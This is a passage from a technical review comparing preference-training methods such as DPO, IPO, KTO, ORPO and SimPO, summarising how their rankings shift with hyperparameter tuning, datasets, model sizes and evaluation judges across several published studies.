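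Before adding beta, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested what the separate SFT stage does. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, using only UltraFeedback, with its chosen responses as the SFT examples:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO with its SFT term, after SFT | 13.4 | 7.7 |
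| ORPO without its SFT term, after SFT | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO, after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Starting from a better model did not improve results with the original ORPO loss. Removing the SFT term from the loss brought ORPO level with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. DPO still scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Removing the SFT term helped ASFT much less, raising its score from 14.5 to 16.4.

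This casts doubt on ORPO's low place in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, where it kept its SFT term and finished last of the five methods on Llama-3-Base. But the version that ties with DPO no longer trains in a single stage, which was ORPO's main attraction. Dropping the SFT term may also weaken ORPO at math, since adding one helped SimPO in Meng and colleagues' tests, but Gorbatovski and colleagues tested these models only on chat benchmarks.

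### Near ties among the pairwise methods

With the full search, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results on UltraFeedback. Brackets show confidence intervals for Arena-Hard, and standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about 0.8.

| Method | Loss | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.27 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.25 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 5.52 |
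| IPO | pairwise | 28.18 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.65 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 5.31 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.82 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 5.31 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.21 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.19 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 5.14 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.15 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 5.16 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.82 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 4.96 |

The four pairwise methods score within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and the weakest of them beats the best pointwise method by 3.6 points. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points here, compared with 3.8 points on Llama-3-Base in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. DPO's best beta was 0.003, far below the 0.1 that Saeidi and colleagues used, so earlier comparisons may well have run DPO with a poor setting.

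Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between the pairwise and pointwise methods could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight methods pairwise and the other four pointwise. If the labels made no difference, any of these assignments would be just as likely to produce a large gap. The pairwise methods actually average 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones on the length-controlled win rate, and no other assignment gives a gap that large, so $p = 1/70 = 0.014$, the lowest value this test can produce.

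The raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all gave the same $p$. The four results are not independent, because all the scores come from the same eight trained models. The MT-Bench result is still useful because its judge, Kimi K2.5, is unrelated to the GPT-4 family that labelled the training data.

The methods differ much less on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The pairwise group leads by 1.5 points on the raw win rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, both with $p = 0.014$. Its lead is 0.5 points on the length-controlled win rate ($p = 0.057$) and 0.01 on MT-Bench ($p = 0.44$).

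On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But some differences among the pairwise methods remained after equal tuning. IPO had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 24.5 against SimPO's 23.1. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led IPO by 22.3 to 15.9, and their confidence intervals were far apart. That 6.4-point gap is twice the gap between IPO and the pointwise Cal-DPO, which scored 12.7.

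IPO's result on Mistral is also the clearest sign of how much tuning can change a method's score. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model on the same two datasets, and their IPO model scored 11.8, the lowest of the five methods. Here IPO scores more than twice that and ranks first of eight. SimPO's score rose only from 21.5 to 23.1. The two teams' code and sampling also differ, but the most likely cause of IPO's gain is a poor setting for it in the earlier work.

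The ranking also depends on the amount of SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B runs with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat in the SFT stage. All methods reached at least 95% of their final quality with about 10% of the data, roughly 21,000 examples. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% even ASFT outperformed ORPO and SimPO. A developer with only a few thousand SFT examples would see a different ranking from the one in the table.

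### One model, two datasets

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit TL;DR, which contains 73,396 pairs of Reddit post summaries labeled with human preferences. They used a separate SFT stage and searched for settings again. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. The UltraFeedback runs started from a model of the same size and family, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of changing the dataset, although the SFT data and the evaluation also change.

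| Method | TL;DR, win rate | UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rate | UltraFeedback, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.6 | 5.02 | 3.33 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.36 | 3.74 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.33 | 3.81 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.56 | 3.82 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.24 | 3.71 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.62 | 3.70 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.43 | 3.81 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.67 | 3.67 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.63 | 3.73 |

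The rank correlation between TL;DR and UltraFeedback results depends on which benchmark is used for UltraFeedback. With length-controlled win rates it is about −0.7, and the two pointwise methods that lead on TL;DR come last. With MT-Bench it is about +0.5 for the same models. This change of sign suggests that the ranking is mostly noise. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods score between 90.2% and 92.6%, and with 500 posts each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Only ASFT, 5.4 points behind the leader, seems to be really worse.

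Preference training raised the win rate by more than 50 points whichever method was used, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters here. The task may be too easy to separate the methods, because a method that wins nine times in ten has little room to improve. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods appears only at moderate difficulty, and they attribute it to how each loss treats a prompt's average score. Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama model with a clear gap on UltraFeedback, was not run on TL;DR, so these results don't show whether its gap would persist there.

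The TL;DR runs show how easily a bad setting could be mistaken for an effect of the dataset. Tuning beta raised ASFT's win rate there by 43.4 points, so with beta left at 1 it would have won only about 44% of comparisons. A researcher who hadn't tuned beta might have concluded that ASFT doesn't suit summarization. For the same 3B model, ASFT's best beta was 0.001 on TL;DR and 0.2 on UltraFeedback. DPO's changed less, from 0.05 to 0.01. Settings tuned on UltraFeedback can therefore be badly wrong for another dataset, and reusing them there will tend to exaggerate how much the ranking changes.

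### Mathematics without a judge

For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues switched to Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained them on step-by-step solutions from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, with 52,864 preference pairs. Six tests with checkable answers, from school word problems to competition questions, replaced the model judge. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

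| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| APO-Zero | 28.4 | 30.8 |

At 14B, as with the larger chat models, all four pairwise methods score higher than the pointwise ones, though SimPO leads Cal-DPO by only half a point. At 7B the groups overlap, and SimPO scores lower than two pointwise methods.

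Of the four pairwise methods, DPO was last on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, but on mathematics it comes first at both model sizes and SimPO comes last. At 14B, DPO leads SimPO by 1.3 points, well above the variation between repeated rounds of sampling, which was at most 0.4 points for either method. About 0.9 of those points come from one test, MinervaMath, where DPO scored 23.7 and SimPO 18.2. So some real differences among the pairwise methods remain after equal tuning here too, but the method that did best on chat is not the best on mathematics. The model family changed along with the data, so either could explain the change in ranking.

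Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters most, and that the kind of score it uses is secondary. Their most direct evidence comes from using the same score in both kinds of loss. With the score from the variant AlphaPO, the pairwise version beat the pointwise one by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. With the score from f-DPO, another variant, the leads were 0.3 and 0.9.

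The f-DPO runs also count against the second half of the conclusion, that scores are secondary. At 14B the pairwise version scored 28.4, 4.4 points below ordinary DPO. The two methods differ only in the score, so in this case the score mattered far more than the type of loss. The claim holds for the log-ratios of DPO and the odds of ORPO, but a poor choice of score can still lower performance substantially.

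The study provides limited evidence about other data. It omits KTO, the best-known pointwise method and the natural test of the claim about pointwise losses. It uses only training pairs fixed in advance, so the results don't cover on-policy data. UltraFeedback is also its only general chat dataset, since TL;DR covers one narrow task and UltraInteract covers reasoning.

### SimPO and DPO on safety data

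In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. They did not use UltraFeedback. SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF share an aim but come from different sources, so the test resembles deployment, where a chatbot meets questions unlike those in its training data. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the responses.

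In one study, DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO reached almost the same average score when each used its best settings. DPO scored 1.6, length-normalised DPO scored 0.3% higher and SimPO scored 2.7% higher. In direct comparisons, SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. The two length-normalised methods gave shorter answers and drifted less from the SFT model than DPO did. DPO's responses averaged 120 tokens, while length-normalised DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's were 23% shorter.

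SimPO ranks first, as it did on UltraFeedback in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, but its lead is tiny and the search favoured it. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of beta and margin for SimPO, but only six betas for length-normalised DPO and five for DPO, each with the same choices of learning rate and number of passes through the data. The lowest beta they tried for DPO was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best betas on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were lower than that, so DPO might have scored higher on SafeRLHF with a beta below 0.01.

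The methods differ much more when they are not at their best settings. Across all the runs, SimPO and length-normalised DPO scored higher on average than DPO, and many DPO runs learned nothing beyond the SFT model. Lowering DPO's beta tended to improve its score but made the results more erratic. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the methods at their 75th percentile, using runs that beat three quarters of the same method's runs. DPO's response beat SimPO's on 44.3% of prompts in that comparison, and on 47.5% when each method's best runs were compared.

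This robustness probably comes from dividing by length, which both of the steadier methods do. DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its size varies more as responses get longer, and one beta has to suit responses of every length. SimPO's larger grid can't explain the robustness, because length-normalised DPO was also steadier than DPO and had almost as few settings.

### Best run or typical run?

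Which of these comparisons should decide the ranking depends on who will use it. The best run shows what a method can do, which suits a large developer that can run a broad search. A method also shouldn't rank lower because someone tested it with an unreasonable setting as well. An average over runs depends heavily on which settings the researcher included. Ahrabian and colleagues varied DPO's beta over a fifty-fold range, from 0.01 to 0.5, but SimPO's only from 1.0 to 2.5, a range that earlier work had already narrowed. Dropping the two highest betas would probably have raised DPO's average without changing the method. However, they report widening each range until the scores levelled off or became very unstable.

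The argument for judging methods by their typical run is that few people can repeat such a search. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU hours for their experiments. Someone who can do only three runs on a new dataset will probably miss the best settings, so a method that works decently at almost any setting is more useful to them than one that is excellent at a single setting.

A method's best score also rises with the number of runs. Suppose two methods have the same average score, and their runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 24 runs will on average be 1.9 points above that score, and the best of five only 1.2. The method with more runs will then seem to lead by about 0.8 points. SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama 3.1 8B is that large, although SimPO had fewer runs in that comparison.

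Gorbatovski and colleagues report a measure that lies between the two, the average of each method's three best settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method still beats every pointwise one, so that result doesn't hang on single lucky runs. The order among the pairwise methods does change:

| Method | Best run | Average of the three best settings |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 |
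| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |

ORPO drops from first to last when methods are ranked by the average of their three best settings, because its second and third settings averaged only 24.4. SimPO's average is stronger than it looks, since its three best settings were chosen from seven runs, compared with 24 for ORPO.

A fairer report would give the expected best score for a stated number of randomly chosen settings. With one setting, this equals the average over the whole search, and with many it approaches the best run, so readers could look up the score for the number of settings they can try. On SafeRLHF, SimPO would probably have a clear advantage over DPO with one or two settings, and that advantage would shrink as more were tried. The scores would still depend on the range of settings searched, which researchers would have to choose without favouring the method they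 know best.

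## Does the order hold on human-labelled and specialist preference data?

The order holds only partly on human-labelled and specialist data. DPO finishes at or near the top in most comparisons, but IPO and SimPO can rank first on one dataset and last or nearly last on another. Poor hyperparameter settings may explain some of these low rankings, because few of the studies tuned every method separately for each dataset.

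### What the inventors showed

The papers that introduced DPO, KTO and ORPO all include results on human-labelled data, but none tests more than two of the five methods on it.

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same two methods, a small change in its prompt reversed their order. DPO won 47% of comparisons when GPT-4 was asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it was also asked which was more concise.

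The HH-RLHF experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with GPT-4 again as judge. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's own chosen responses. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and using a reward model to pick the best. The four variants covered here came later, so these experiments compare DPO only with older methods.

To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues combined HH-RLHF with OpenAssistant, which contains conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and SHP, whose preferences come from Reddit votes. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset responses that would serve as SFT targets.

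KTO and DPO performed about equally well after an SFT stage. Without one, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Saeidi and colleagues saw a similar pattern on UltraFeedback, so how the two methods compare seems to depend more on the SFT stage than on who labelled the data.

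Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant alone. KTO beat DPO there even when it used only one response per prompt, which cut its training data by 72%. None of these comparisons included IPO, ORPO or SimPO.

Hong and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a controlled test. They trained three small OPT models with ORPO and with DPO, once on HH-RLHF and once on UltraFeedback. The judge was a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on the same dataset. These are the percentages of comparisons that ORPO won against DPO:

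| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 |

The order is much the same on both datasets. DPO beats ORPO on the smallest model, the two are nearly level on the middle one, and ORPO leads on the largest. The gaps are wider on the human-labelled data, but none of them reverses. However, the largest of these models is far smaller than those in the UltraFeedback comparisons, and the comparison again omits IPO, KTO and SimPO.

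### IPO on summaries and on dialogue

The broadest comparison on human-labelled data is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google. The team did more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They report comparing 17 algorithms, although their results table lists 18. Most are reinforcement learning methods, but seven, including DPO, IPO and KTO, learn directly from preferences or ratings. The comparison does not include SimPO or ORPO.

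The team set up three tasks. Two used TL;DR, one with a learned reward model and the other with a simple rule that rewarded overlap with the reference summary and penalised length. The third used HH-RLHF with a learned reward model. Every algorithm had the same search budget of three values for each of three settings. The team picked the best runs by reward and overlap with reference texts. A judge model then compared these runs' responses to 200 prompts with the SFT model's.

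They report win rates only for the two tasks with a learned reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the seven direct methods scored as follows:

| Method | TL;DR, win rate over SFT | HH-RLHF, win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

IPO ties with DPO on TL;DR, but on HH-RLHF it barely beats the SFT model and falls below KTO. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance variation in the prompts can't easily explain IPO's 18-point drop between the two datasets. GPO, a general family that includes both DPO and IPO, drops by 15 points. A smaller judge, with 2 billion parameters, gives IPO 66% on TL;DR and 48% on HH-RLHF, so the drop doesn't depend on the judge's size.

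The rank correlation between the two datasets is about 0.7 across all 18 algorithms, but only about 0.25 among the seven direct methods. Some of the overall agreement comes from reinforcement learning methods that do badly on both datasets, such as deep Q-networks, with 35% and 42%. A developer choosing between DPO variants would learn little about their order on dialogue from their order on summaries, apart from DPO's place at the top.

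Spangher and colleagues compare the methods using win rates and training reward curves, without describing a formula for combining ranks across tasks. They name IPO, DPO, best-of-N and two reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, as consistently top-performing, but IPO's result on HH-RLHF doesn't fit that description.

The settings may have caused IPO's fall. Its selected run on HH-RLHF used a learning rate ten times higher than its run on TL;DR, and IPO's own regularisation weight was set to zero. The team warns that some runs earn high rewards while producing repetitive text. Reward helped decide which runs they kept, so they could have kept a poor IPO model over a better one.

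Part of DPO's lead may come from fresh data. The team's version collects new preferences during training, and they mention doing this only for DPO. The other studies tested offline DPO.

### SimPO's changing place

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests SimPO on both of these human-labelled datasets and on UltraFeedback. The paper mainly proposes SamPO, which computes DPO's loss from the same number of tokens in each response so that length doesn't distort the loss.

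They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, and GPT-4 Turbo compared 256 responses from each model with those of the SFT model. On UltraFeedback, they trained Tulu 2 13B, which had been through SFT only, and the finished chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The UltraFeedback columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR | UltraFeedback, Tulu 2 13B | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
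|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5 | 61.0 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.5 | 73.6 | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 86.1 | 45.7 | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 69.0 | 58.1 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TDPO | 52.5 | 47.8 | 11.5 | 24.6 |
| BCO | 65.9 | 50.6 | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| SimPO | 78.9 | 33.3 | 7.8 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 82.8 | 65.7 | 17.6 | 32.0 |
| Iterative SamPO | 79.1 | 73.6 | 17.5 | 35.1 |

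The iterative versions update the reference model during training. TDPO adds a constraint on each token, and BCO is meant to be more robust to noisy preferences.

SimPO comes fourth of nine on HH-RLHF, ahead of DPO, and last on TL;DR, where it loses to the SFT model two times out of three. On UltraFeedback, it comes last when training starts from Tulu 2 and third when it starts from Llama 3. Changing the starting model therefore moves SimPO six places, one more than switching from HH-RLHF to TL;DR.

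SimPO's lead over DPO on HH-RLHF is also small, at 4.4 points, which is only slightly more than its standard error. SimPO's responses averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one case the dataset's preferred response offered to provide links, and SimPO's entire answer was "Sure!". Lu and colleagues consider many of these answers oversimplified, even though GPT-4 Turbo often preferred them to the SFT model's. Few developers would choose this model over DPO's for such a small lead.

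SimPO's last place on TL;DR is probably due to its settings. Lu and colleagues gave DPO a beta of 0.05 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on TL;DR, but used the same beta and margin for SimPO on both. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on TL;DR, using a model of similar size, SimPO and DPO performed equally well.

Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between HH-RLHF and TL;DR is about −0.1, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicts its rank on the other. SimPO, iterative DPO and DPO with an SFT term, which falls from first to eighth, account for nearly all the disagreement. The other six finish in the same order on both datasets, except that SamPO and its iterative version swap places. This shows that the disagreement isn't spread evenly, though leaving out the methods that moved most is bound to make the rest look stable.

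Lu and colleagues left IPO and KTO out of the human-labelled columns partly because of how they scored in earlier tests on UltraFeedback with Tulu 2, where DPO scored 15.0, KTO 12.3 and IPO 8.3. This assumes that a method that does poorly on UltraFeedback will do poorly elsewhere. IPO's tie with DPO on TL;DR in the Google study suggests that this isn't a safe assumption.

### Safety data

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on a mixture of preference pairs. About half came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and the rest from PKU-SafeRLHF, where one response in each pair was safe and the other unsafe. All four methods started from the same LLaMA-7B model, whose SFT data contained no safety examples.

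The researchers tested the models on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two other sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses, and its safety verdicts agreed with human annotators' 98.4% of the time. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model wrongly answered at a low sampling temperature:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
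|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |

DPO beats KTO, and KTO beats ORPO, on all three test sets. The order is the same at a high temperature. On held-out prompts from the training source, the three methods are within 6 points of each other, but on DataAdvisor the gap between DPO and ORPO reaches almost 48 points. DPO wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests, so its lead doesn't come from refusing everything.

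The leading method differs on other criteria. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar instructions. But both often gave less concise answers than the SFT model, while PPO's tended to be more concise. PPO also best balanced brevity with proactivity (suggesting a safe alternative when refusing a request).

ORPO did poorly on safety although it beat DPO on OPT-1.3B, so its advantage on larger OPT models doesn't simply continue as models grow. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in its loss limits how well it generalises. The settings could also matter, because each of the three DPO-type methods had only one published configuration. For example, KTO used the same learning rate as DPO, although it usually needs a higher one.

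### Emotional support, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) compared all five methods on a specialist task in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*. They wanted models to choose suitable strategies when comforting someone, such as validating an emotion or offering another perspective. They expanded 100 example conversations into 423 by exploring alternative replies.

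The ESC-Pro dataset is specialised but not human-labelled, because GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored the new replies. People checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged the chosen reply's strategy better in 61% of comparisons and the rejected reply's better in 15%.

Zhao and colleagues trained three chat models with both full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains small added matrices. The table gives each model's macro F1 score for choosing among eight strategies. This score runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare strategies as much weight as common ones.

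| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | Gemma 2 9B, full | Gemma 2 9B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 30.3 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 33.1 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| IPO | 35.5 | 33.0 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| KTO | 32.6 | 32.8 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 39.7 | 35.9 |
| ORPO | 30.5 | 31.5 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 | 32.4 |
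| SimPO | 29.1 | 33.4 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 35.0 |

DPO ranks first or second in every column. SimPO's rank depends heavily on the kind of training. With full fine-tuning it comes last on Llama and Gemma and fourth on Qwen, but with LoRA it comes second on Llama, third on Gemma and first on Qwen. ORPO comes last of the five on every model with LoRA. The correlation between the full fine-tuning and LoRA rankings is 0.2 on Llama, 0.4 on Qwen and 0.6 on Gemma, even though the data and the starting model are the same.

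The gap between the best and worst methods is also wider with full fine-tuning, at 6 to 13 points compared with 3 to 4 with LoRA. Zhao and colleagues kept DPO's training settings for all the methods and adjusted only the settings in each loss, so the other methods may not have had a suitable learning rate. LoRA may limit the damage from an unsuitable setting because it gives the model fewer ways to change.

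They conclude that every preference method beats SFT, but with full fine-tuning, SimPO has a lower macro F1 score than SFT on Llama and Gemma, and IPO has a lower one on Gemma. SimPO trails KTO on Gemma by 13 points in macro F1, but by less than one point when common strategies count for more, so its weakness there is mainly in choosing the rarer strategies.

### The orders side by side

The table below ranks the five methods covered here, leaving out any that the study did not test. For ESC-Pro, the ranks are based on macro F1 averaged over the three models.

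| Training data | Study and model | Judge or measure | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP, without SFT | Ethayarajh and colleagues, Llama 7B to 30B | GPT-4 | 2 | – | 1 | – | – |
| HH-RLHF | Hong and colleagues, OPT-1.3B | Reward model | 2 | – | – | 1 | – |
| HH-RLHF | Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
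| TL;DR | Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | 1= | 1= | 3 | – | – |
| HH-RLHF | Lu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | – | – | – | 1 |
| TL;DR | Lu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF | Janiak and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Harmful requests answered | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| ESC-Pro, full fine-tuning | Zhao and colleagues, three models | Strategy choice | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
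| ESC-Pro, LoRA | Zhao and colleagues, three models | Strategy choice | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Comparing rows from different studies can't isolate the effect of the data. The three HH-RLHF rows use different models, judges and comparison methods, so DPO's first place in one and second place in the others doesn't show that its performance changed. The rows also can't be combined into one ranking. ORPO beats DPO in one row and SimPO beats it in another, but no study here compares ORPO with SimPO on human-labelled data.

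Pairs of rows from the same study are more informative. In the Google study, IPO falls behind KTO when the data changes from summaries to dialogue, and in the study by Lu and colleagues, DPO and SimPO swap places. But SimPO goes from last to first between the two ESC-Pro rows, which use identical data. A change in the training procedure can reorder the methods at least as much as a change of dataset, so even a reversal within one study may not be due to the data.

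## Does the order hold on the larger mixtures used to train open models?

Teams that build open models have published little evidence on this question. The two comparisons with the most detailed scores come from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and their collaborators. In both, length-normalised DPO ranked above SimPO. Neither includes IPO, KTO or ORPO, and the better-known one used UltraFeedback for training rather than Ai2's own mixture. Later reports on open models describe the preference data in much more detail than the reasons for choosing a particular loss.

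### The Tülu 3 mixture

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Training had three stages: SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The data for the preference stage came from an adapted version of the UltraFeedback procedure, with an updated pool of models and GPT-4o as the rater. The response with the highest average rating was the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response was the rejected one. Some pairs were partly on-policy, with one response from the SFT checkpoint and the other from a different model.

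The 8B model's mixture has 271,409 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback. About 43% of the pairs reuse prompts from the SFT stage, and 35% have prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. 6% come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the remaining 15% use prompts from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The 70B model's mixture has 334,302 pairs.

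### Eleven runs on UltraFeedback

Lambert and colleagues chose an algorithm by training an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback alone, so their results can't show how the methods rank on the mixture. They compared the methods by average score on about a dozen tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety. Only one of these tests was AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO had its original lead.

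| Method | Learning rate | Beta | Passes through the data | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 (margin 1) | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 (margin 3) | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0325 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
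| Length-normalised DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was the only method to beat the starting checkpoint, and it did so in two of its six runs. SimPO and PPO had two runs each, and standard DPO had one. If Lambert and colleagues had tried just two of the six length-normalised settings, picked at random, there would have been a 40% chance that neither beat the checkpoint.

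The table has too few runs to rank length-normalised DPO against standard DPO. The only standard run made three passes through the data. For length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5 and the same learning rate, cutting the passes from three to one raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. Half that gain would have brought standard DPO almost level with the best run in the table. The standard run also used a beta far above the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found for Llama 3.1 8B.

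SimPO's deficit is harder to blame on the number of runs. Only one of the six length-normalised runs scored below SimPO's best, so any two of them would have included a better result. The choice of settings is a more serious problem. Both SimPO runs used the same learning rate and batch size, and their betas and margins followed the recommendations of Meng and colleagues, who had tuned them for other starting models and mainly for chat. A single bad setting can lower a score considerably. With a beta of 2, length-normalised DPO scored 8.9 points below the checkpoint and worse than either SimPO run.

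These results show that SimPO with borrowed settings harmed this checkpoint, which is useful to developers who plan to copy published settings. They don't show that SimPO would have lost if its settings had been properly tuned.

### PPO, and a mixture chosen with one loss

Lambert and colleagues later compared PPO and DPO on a version of their own preference mixture. They trained a reward model on the mixture's pairs, then ran PPO on the same prompts with several penalty strengths and learning-rate schedules. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's, whereas Ivison and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead.

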